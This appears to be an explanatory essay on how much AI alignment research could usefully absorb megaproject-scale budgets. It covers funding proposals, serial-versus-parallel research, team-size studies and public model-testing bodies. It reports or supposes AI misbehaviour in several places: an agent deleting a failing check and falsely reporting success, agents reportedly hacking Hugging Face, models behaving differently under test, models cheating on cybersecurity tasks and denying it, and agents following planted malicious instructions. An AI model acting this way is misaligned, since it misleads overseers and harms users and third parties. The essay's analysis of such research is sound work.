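# Which AI alignment research could use a megaproject's budget

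## Alignment research and the proposals to fund it on a large scale

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. It is part of AI safety, which also covers criminal misuse, model security and public policy. For most of its history, alignment research had very few people and very little money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. Since then, and especially since 2023, think tanks, columnists and government agencies have proposed programmes costing from tens of millions to tens of billions of dollars.

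### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models in stages. In the first stage, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each wrong guess, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The network learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning this way, but it still only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

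Post-training is the training after this first pass, and it shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and set it problems that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must run correctly. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Developers then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools (a browser, a file system, a command line) and letting it repeatedly take an action, receive the result and pick the next action.

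Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to repair the checkout page on the shop's website and make sure all the automatic checks pass. The agent cannot find the fault, so it deletes the failing check and reports that everything passes, but customers still cannot pay. Nobody programmed the agent to do this, but post-training could plausibly produce this behavior if passing checks earned a high score whether or not the software worked. Far more serious cases have occurred. In 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, mentions the incident in its update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* because the chief scientist of its grantee Redwood Research helped investigate it.

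Alignment remains unsolved because developers can train only on what they can score, and a score never fully captures what they want. The gap widens as models take on work that their graders cannot judge well. Testing is of limited help because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers also cannot determine a model's aims by inspecting its weights. The US government acknowledged a similar limitation in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in a passage that the trade publication Breaking Defense highlighted: technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".

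### What counts as a megaproject

Scholars of large construction and engineering projects usually define a megaproject as one that costs a billion dollars or more. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg uses this threshold, as does Oxford's Saïd Business School, where he taught. The school reports that of 3,022 projects in one sample, 27% came in on budget or better, and only 0.2% were on budget, on time and as beneficial as promised. The sample covers railways, computer systems and similar projects, where people can at least agree on whether the work is finished. Alignment has no agreed end point, so a programme could spend its whole budget on schedule and leave experts disagreeing about whether it had achieved anything.

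People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, use a lower threshold for what counts as a megaproject. *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* roughly defines one as a project that productively spends more than $100 million a year. It also warns against valuing a project for how much it spends, since a smaller project with the same effect would be better.

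Some alignment proposals would cost more than a billion dollars and others less, so a megaproject can be defined here as a coordinated programme with a budget of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Coordination is part of the definition because a foundation can give out a billion dollars in a few hundred unrelated grants without running a megaproject.

### Manhattan Projects and a CERN

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (May 2023) was an early and fairly detailed proposal for the US government to compel the leading AI companies into a joint venture with federal officials. The venture would agree on safety protocols, and the most dangerous training runs would take place only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Outside scientists would get access to the internals of large models, and the government would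 get its own cloud platform for training. The proposal named a sum of "several billion dollars"; the original Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in today's money.

Much of that money would have gone to computing power for training models rather than to alignment research. The author wanted the state to train models far more powerful than any company could then justify commercially, arguing that this was the only way to learn what such models do years before they reach the market. This argument is little help in estimating how many billions alignment researchers could have used.

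Other proposals focused more on research. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" to gather leading scientists to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal called for a similar effort devoted to neglected, high-risk approaches to alignment, and presented it to conservatives as the route to lasting American dominance. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposed employing hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and engineers, with computing resources to match those of the top companies. It argued that good salaries might also draw skilled people away from making AI more powerful.

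The Manhattan comparison can imply very different budgets, depending on whether cost is adjusted for inflation or measured as a share of GDP. The $24 billion figure is the whole cost of the bomb, adjusted for inflation. According to an article in Lawfare, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4% of US GDP a year, which would be $100 billion a year today. The proposals for alignment alone are all far smaller than that.

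A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, is different again, though it often goes by the same nickname. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and lists seven features that would make this less dangerous. Alignment research would be one part of such a project and would compete for money and chips with work on making the system more capable.

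European proposals tend to invoke CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes the largest budget among them, €30–35 billion over three years. The institution's core mission would be the scientific problem of trustworthy AI, which it would pursue through several research bets at once, but the budget is meant to secure competitive computing infrastructure. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion of investment in AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025 and spoke of replicating CERN's success. That plan was for European AI in general, not for alignment specifically.

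Some people who worry a great deal about AI criticize the CERN idea. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who supports it, admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed proposal that deals with feasibility and with the incentives of companies and states. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects the premise, arguing that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will rather than research, and that governments should first agree a treaty with red lines and then set up a body to verify it. If that is right, even a well-run research programme would not address the main shortage. But a treaty would still require someone to invent ways of telling whether a model is safe.

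### Smaller plans with firmer numbers

The Federation of American Scientists costed its proposal more carefully than most. Its memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced models. The Federation proposes spending $155–275 million to set up the new centre and $67–155 million a year to run it. The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to withstand foreign intelligence services. Testing and emergency advice to the president come first in the memo, which also includes research on alignment and control. The proposal counts as a megaproject only by the lower definition, and only at the upper end of its cost range.

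The US government has taken one step of its own. Its Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on AI interpretability (understanding what models compute), AI control (keeping models within limits even if they are misaligned) and adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to trick them). The plan did not include a budget for the programme. It gave the lead to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which launched the resulting programme with the National Science Foundation on June 1, 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that public money is needed because these problems lack immediate commercial uses, so industry leaves them underexplored. The accompanying report (DARPA, 2026) describes the aim as reducing the risk of such research until frontier companies will invest in it themselves.

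AI Forge is a modest programme. Griffin (2026) reports in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* that each project pays between $750,000 and $3 million. In August the programme's portal, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. If every institution won one project at the top of the range, the total would be $387 million.

### What alignment receives now

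The newest spending figures come from different kinds of source. The Federation of American Scientists compared the budgets of CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Coefficient Giving published its own totals. The funding platform Manifund keeps a running table of thirteen funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026) on the contracts for computing capacity that Anthropic signed within eleven months.

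| Money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, yearly budget in mid-2025 | $10 million | Federation of American Scientists |
| UK AISI, initial funding | £100 million | Federation of American Scientists |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security, 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, same work, expected for 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Thirteen funders together, expected for 2026 | about $1.85 billion | sum of the figures in Manifund |
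| Anthropic's computing contracts, mostly over ten years | up to $517 billion | Huxiu |

Spread evenly over ten years, the Anthropic contracts would come to about $50 billion a year, more than 25 times what all thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. The comparison is rough because neither figure measures alignment research alone. Anthropic's computers will mostly serve customers and train new models, though some will run alignment experiments. The philanthropic total counts some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and includes policy work, training courses and security, so the amount that reaches alignment research must be a good deal smaller.

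The companies' own spending on alignment is harder to estimate. In a separate submission, the International Center for Future Generations put safety at about 2% of the AI industry's research and development budget. It compared this with 50–90% in other industries, a range high enough to make the comparison somewhat suspect.

*A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding had overtaken philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national institutes. Coefficient Giving's growth since then has very probably made philanthropy the larger funder again. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is several times the size of the UK's Alignment Project, which OpenAI describes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* as an international fund of just over £27 million. Governments do have money for AI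 more broadly. In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for using AI in science, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

Much more private money may be on its way. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of every kind if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic has since gone public, Chen (2026) noted in late November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also warned that safety funders are heavily exposed to the valuations of AI companies, so a crash would hit them too. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", according to the Institute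 for Progress. Manifund found that, as of November 1, the foundation had still not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June.

Distributing the money is already difficult. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years and very few advisers who can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

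### Which research could use the money

A budget of billions is therefore now realistic. It is harder to say which alignment research could turn that budget into results, and the candidates differ greatly in what the money would buy.

- Evaluation infrastructure would give researchers shared software and secure facilities for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
- Researchers build model organisms by deliberately giving a model a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding or fixing it.
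- Expert feedback data would record specialists' judgements of work that ordinary graders cannot assess, for use in training and in testing methods of oversight.
- Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally.
- Work on mathematical guarantees, including the Safeguarded AI programme of the British research agency ARIA, aims at machine-checked proofs that a system meets a written specification.
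- In automated alignment research, AI agents propose alignment methods, run the experiments and read the results.
- Reserved compute is computing power set aside for alignment researchers, as OpenAI promised in 2023 to do with a fifth of what it had secured by then.
- Conceptual work seeks the right definitions, problems and theories before there is anything to measure.

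## What lets research turn money into results

A research agenda is a line of research with its own central problem, methods and idea of success. Its capacity to absorb money is the extent to which extra spending still produces extra results, rather than just more activity. Hiring staff, running chips and publishing papers are activity. A result is something other people can use, such as a test that reliably detects a flaw or a training method that still works when another laboratory tries it.

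A research agenda can be well worth funding even if it can't use much money. Suppose five theorists need $2 million a year to work out what it means for a model to have a goal. That might be the best $2 million anyone spends on alignment, because without it the five would take other jobs. Another $98 million a year would mostly buy them colleagues with different interests and a lot of management. A funder with a billion dollars should fund the five theorists and find other uses for the rest.

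More results also don't necessarily reduce risk. A laboratory could spend $100 million recording how thousands of models answer trick questions, and every entry might be accurate and reusable without making any future model safer. Some research may even increase risk, if its results help companies build powerful models before anyone knows how to control them.

### Five conditions

An agenda can absorb a lot of money to the extent that it meets five conditions.

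1. The work divides into parts. Running a model through ten thousand separate test tasks meets this condition, because ten thousand computers can take one each. A long proof fails it if every step depends on the one before.
2. Results can be graded. Anyone can check whether the code for an experiment runs and gives the right output. Nobody has a comparable check for the claim that an experiment on a small, weak model also holds for a large, strong one.
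3. Equipment or labour is the scarce input, rather than ideas. A team that has designed an experiment but lacks the chips to run it meets this condition. A team that does not know what to measure fails it, however many chips it has.
4. Results add up. When a laboratory reads a stretch of DNA, that stretch stays read and fits next to its neighbours. Rival definitions of a "goal" do not combine like this, and choosing one usually means dropping the others.
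5. The target holds still long enough to build for. Astronomers can spend fifteen years on a telescope because the stars will still be there. A tool for reading the internals of one type of neural network may be obsolete on completion if developers have moved to another type.

The fifth condition matters more for a megaproject than for a small grant. If a two-year grant funds the wrong tool, the funding soon ends. Saïd Business School notes that high early costs tend to lock large projects in, and that long schedules leave plenty of time for the plan to change.

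### How far extra people shorten the work

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks warned against treating workers and time as interchangeable. He pointed out that cost rises with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but progress does not. Workers and months are interchangeable only for jobs like reaping wheat, which workers can divide up without talking to one another.

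On most projects, people have to talk to one another. If each of n people must coordinate with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred people make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in staff brings a 110-fold increase in pairs. This is an upper limit, since managers can split a large staff into groups that rarely need to consult one another, but only if the work can be divided that way.

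New people also need training. Brooks imagined three programmers with a four-month job who take two months to finish the first quarter. To save the deadline, their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so the three of them use up three unplanned person-months, and the team must also divide the remaining work again. The project finishes as late as it would have without the newcomers. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification.

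Even perfect communication would not help with serial work, whose steps must follow one another. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and it applies equally to people. Let s be the serial share of a job and N the number of workers. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With N workers, the serial share of the work takes as long as it would with one, and the rest takes one Nth of the time. If a tenth of the work is serial, a thousand workers give a speedup of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. A job that would take one person 100 years takes them about ten, nearly all of it spent on the serial part. If half the work is serial, the speedup is about 2 and the job takes about fifty years. If s is the serial share, the speedup can't exceed 1/s, however many workers there are.

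Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a bigger computer to solve the same problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but they measured 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the simulations to suit the machine, which increased the parallel work but left the serial work about the same.

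The objection also applies to some alignment research. With a hundred times the budget, a testing team can try a hundred times as many situations, and the extra coverage is useful even if the first report arrives no sooner. But when a field is waiting for a missing concept, there is no larger version of the problem to spend the money on, so Amdahl's original formula is the better guide.

### Soares on serial time

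Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for alignment theory, has argued that adding people would not speed up some alignment research. His *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 divide into four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

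In this model, forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 working through the short ones. Adding a forty-first person or ten billion dollars would save no time. Soares wrote the post for researchers who defend making AI more capable by saying that it also helps alignment. If AGI is 26 years away, he argues, bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if doing so completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because the long pieces would still take 25 years.

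As a rule of thumb, Soares considers work parallel when it is close to observing how current models behave. With good enough tools, many people could study how one particular model thinks. He considers work serial when it requires the right concepts or a theory of minds. In his reading of history, technical fields often grow up around "subtly-bad framings and concepts", and replacing them takes a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years of frantic effort at the end will not be enough.

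One reader of the post objected that its examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, and that engineers could work on it in great numbers once somebody had invented the framework. A third suggested that rough alignment techniques might be good enough for the next generation of models, which could then help align their successors, so nobody would need to finish the 25-year pieces first. Another objection was that people may need the results of parallel research to find out which serial work matters.

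The toy model's numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the serial share of alignment research. The model also leaves out uncertainty about which path leads to a solution. If every promising path takes exactly 30 years, ten theorists on ten paths are no faster than one. But if each path has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average, the first of ten independent paths succeeds after three years on average. Reality is probably somewhere in between, since any deep theory takes at least a few years. Paying for more theorists can therefore bring a breakthrough forward without dividing the work. Even a hundred theorists would probably cost only tens of millions of dollars a year.

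### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A large programme also needs a way to tell good work from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. People can check whether a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has succeeded, and experts agree on the result. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

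Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they use. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people make systematic errors in judging it, because adding more reviewers does not correct those errors.

Alignment has more of these tasks than most fields. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm once released, and they cannot safely release it to find out. Instead, they test weaker models or build artificial situations, then judge how well the results apply to the real case. The first clear sign of a bad judgement might be a disaster, whereas in physics later experiments usually expose such mistakes.

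Crisp tasks suit large budgets because a funder can pay for a thousand attempts and keep the best. When a task is hard to supervise, the same procedure selects the attempts that look best to reviewers, including those with mistakes the reviewers are bad at noticing. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a particular danger when AI agents do the research.

They also warn about combining evidence from studies that share an assumption or a method, because such studies tend to be wrong together. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging all n gives as much information as 1/(r + (1 − r)/n) independent studies. This is Amdahl's formula with correlation in place of the serial share. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand studies give as much information as about 9.9 independent ones. A megaproject that pays a thousand teams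 to use one standard method could therefore end up with far less evidence than its number of publications suggests.

### Do large teams do different science?

If large budgets mean large teams, they may also change the kind of research people do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index based on later citations. For each paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

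disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later researchers treat the paper as a fresh starting point, and a negative score means they usually cite it together with the work it built on.

The preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), used a somewhat smaller collection and found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. About two thirds of the effect of team size remained when the researchers compared the same scientists' work on teams of different sizes and allowed for subject matter.

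The preprint's data left out conference papers, and the pattern did not appear consistently in engineering and computing, where people publish mainly at conferences. Most AI research also appears at conferences, so the pattern may not hold for alignment. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large teams, perhaps because reviewers are cautious or because a funded plan is hard to abandon. A government programme made up of small teams might therefore produce no more disruptive work than one made up of large teams.

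Other researchers dispute whether the advantage exists. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen et al., 2024) controlled for changes in citation habits and found that disruption rose very slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which the paper describes as noise.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute large teams' lower disruption scores to their longer reference lists. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later work citing the paper will also cite one of them, which raises B and lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until large and small teams had lists of similar length, the trend reversed. They then scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. On this measure, disruption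 rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was also much better than the original score at separating Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers.

Wu and two other colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), arguing that the new measure can hardly recognise work that builds on earlier work. Negative scores mark such work, but the measure cannot give one against any reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper being scored, and a famous paper has many such references. Of 511 Nobel papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and 106 of those became positive on the new one. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and colleagues still found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly develops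 earlier ideas. This supports only half of the original claim, because it does not show that small teams are more disruptive.

More data may not settle whether studies of team size should control for reference lists. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that reference lists may be part of how team size affects research, in which case controlling for them removes some of the real effect. Not controlling for them risks mistaking a change in citation habits for a change in science. None of these studies measures what happens when a funder enlarges a team, so they are weak evidence for or against a megaproject. James Evans, one of the original researchers, advised funders in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate efforts. A large budget can pay for that if its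 managers don't merge the efforts.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is probably the best example of research that turned a very large budget into results. Its goal was to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. Many biologists expected it to fail. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated it would take 100 years, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. At 1985 speeds, it would have taken about that long. The project finished in 2003, more than two years early and under budget, according to three of its leaders, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), in *The Human Genome Project*.

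Sequencing met the five conditions unusually well. Twenty centres in six countries could read different stretches at the same time. The project set a 99.99% accuracy standard, and centres checked a random selection of one another's files. Finished stretches joined into chromosomes, and the genome did not change during the work.

The only condition the Human Genome Project had to create for itself was that equipment be the main limit on progress. *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology* puts the early cost of sequencing at about $10 a base, or $30 billion for a single genome. Early money therefore went into better chemistry, software and automation. Once these worked, the project mainly needed machines and people to run them. The Whitehead Institute's grant summary on Grantome describes converting a "pilot project to a production center", with a target of at least 750 million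 finished bases a year at 10 cents each. The best laboratories read about 1,000 bases a day in the mid-1980s, and by January 2000 the project's twenty centres together were reading 1,000 a second.

Most of the Human Genome Project's budget went into learning how to sequence a human genome and into related work. *Personalised Medicine* gives a total of $2.7 billion, which also covered mapping, the genomes of other species and research on ethics. Sequencing a second human genome with the technology of 2003 would have cost up to $50 million.

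Even so, there was a limit to how quickly the centres could use more money. Collins and colleagues report that attempts to raise output by more than two- or threefold in a year "nearly always failed". In 1999 the leaders asked for a tenfold increase within months, and the centres managed it, although their new machines worked badly at first. By then they had done years of pilot work, and competition from Celera, a private company using a different method, probably helped too.

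The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg was among those who objected that sequencing the genome would reveal very little because so little of it codes for proteins. The objection proved wrong, but success at sequencing, even at a lower cost, could not by itself have shown that.

### Special relativity

Bowkis and colleagues cite physicists' long belief in the aether as a case of poor judgement by a whole field. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through this invisible medium. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of it in 1887 and found none. Albert Einstein's special relativity, which does without the aether, appeared in 1905.

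In the 18 years between the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity, more money could have paid for better instruments and more repetitions of the experiment, but it could not so easily have produced the idea that observers in relative motion may disagree about whether two events happen at the same time. Einstein, then a patent examiner in Bern, published the theory alone. The argument was too compact to divide among a large staff, and experts could not judge it quickly because it changed what they meant by time.

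Special relativity built partly on earlier results. Hendrik Lorentz had found its central equations while trying to preserve the aether theory, and Einstein kept the equations but dropped Lorentz's explanation. One famous success is weak evidence of how often lone theorists succeed, and more people thinking independently might have reached special relativity sooner. But a large institute founded in 1890 to study the aether would have hired staff and built instruments to investigate something that does not exist.

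## Public infrastructure for testing AI models

A simple evaluation could test for the behavior of the agent that deleted a failing check from a shop's website. A researcher could copy the website, introduce a fault that the agent being tested cannot repair, ask it to make all the checks pass, and record whether it admits failure or tampers with the checks. A competent engineer might build this evaluation in a few days.

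A large public budget for testing AI models would mostly pay for the infrastructure needed to repeat tests on every new frontier model for years, which takes far more than running them once. Agents need isolated environments, where they can run commands without reaching outside computers. A single task, such as fixing a broken website, covers very little of what agents do, so someone has to write a whole library of tasks. Skilled people have to attempt the same tasks, because a score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Tests that touch on biological weapons need secure buildings, and permanent staff have to keep everything working as models change. Testing a model before its release also requires the developer's consent or a law that overrides it.

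### The cost of one long task

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take the form

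p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

To place a task on this curve, METR has to know how long the task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed.

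*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal post, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. At $1 million, that is about $310 an hour, or $20,000 per task, excluding task design. Failed attempts raise the cost, since only successful ones count towards the average. If half the attempts failed after the full 32 hours, two successes would cost about $40,000.

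METR then tests an agent by running it six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repair. Staff also have to check for cheating. Automatic tools and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which scores to change.

This checking can change the results a great deal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was only 26.1%. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. A testing body that saves money on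 reviewers may therefore publish scores that are badly wrong.

### The national testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself in a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, as the "world's largest and best-funded team" working on the risks of advanced AI. It has put its funding at £66 million a year, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff. Many came from AI companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon.

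The institute publishes software as well as findings. In July 2026 it reported on tests of five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. Its 2025 budget of $10 million would pay for human attempts at no more than ten sets of 50 long tasks, with nothing left for staff. It has still produced useful comparisons. In September 2025 it found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on as agents built on leading American models. CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies that develop them.

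The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, started with €46.5 million and had more than 125 staff by 2025, though many of them work on other parts of AI policy. It has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself or through outside experts, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office still needs people who can do the testing, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help.

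On these figures, the three bodies together spend well under $200 million a year. The case for a much larger budget depends on three claims: that many people can divide up the testing, that testers can reuse a good test on each new model, and that too few tests exist because whoever pays for one shares the benefit with everyone else. If all three are true, public money would produce many results that nobody else would fund.

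### Dividing up the tests

Some testing is very easy to split among many people. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. The tracker also draws on public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. Since September 2024, participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models for a little over $1 million in prizes, or about 12 cents a conversation. Such testing can clearly expand, but a hundred times as much would cost only about $100 million in prizes.

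Testing models on long tasks is expensive and will probably become more so. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to 270 hours. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length, at the same hourly price, would cost about $8 million. A year later, the equivalent set would cost about $84 million.

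Time is a constraint as well as money. METR deliberately chooses tasks that people can't split into independent pieces, so hiring more people does not shorten an attempt. Amdahl's law applies here again, with one person's working time as the serial part. A 270-hour attempt takes nearly seven working weeks, and a 2,700-hour attempt takes more than 15 months. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow about twentyfold before the first person finished the longer attempt.

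METR is trying methods that avoid such long attempts. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from a randomly chosen AI model. People using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison measures how much one model improves on another without anyone working for weeks on a baseline, though a single task is weak evidence about research in general.

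Tasks that require judgement are also hard to test in bulk. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. If that progress continues, AI may soon make evaluations much cheaper to design. For now, experienced researchers have to judge the designs, and a larger budget cannot quickly produce more such researchers.

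### How long a test stays useful

The software used to run evaluations is easy to share. AISI gives away Inspect, a framework that connects models to test tasks and records what they do, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) calls it widely adopted. When a team builds its tasks on a common framework, other laboratories can run them without rebuilding everything. Inspect is probably the clearest case in AI testing of public money producing something that many groups use.

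Test tasks become too easy as agents improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measure took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more than 80% of the tasks available early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate depends on where an agent starts to fail, and few very long tasks were left for it to fail on. For many of those, the time a person would need was only an estimate. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

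A test costs more per model if it becomes too easy after only a few models have taken it. Suppose a task costs F to create and V per model to run and review, and m models take it before it becomes too easy. The cost per model is F/m + V. If F is $20,000, creating the task adds $1,000 per model if twenty models take it, but $10,000 if only two do.

Old results can also become hard to compare with new ones. When METR changed its task collection, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, some needed major changes to work with the new tools, and some had never been near the frontier. A testing body that wants a continuous record would have to arrange lasting access to old models, which developers often retire.

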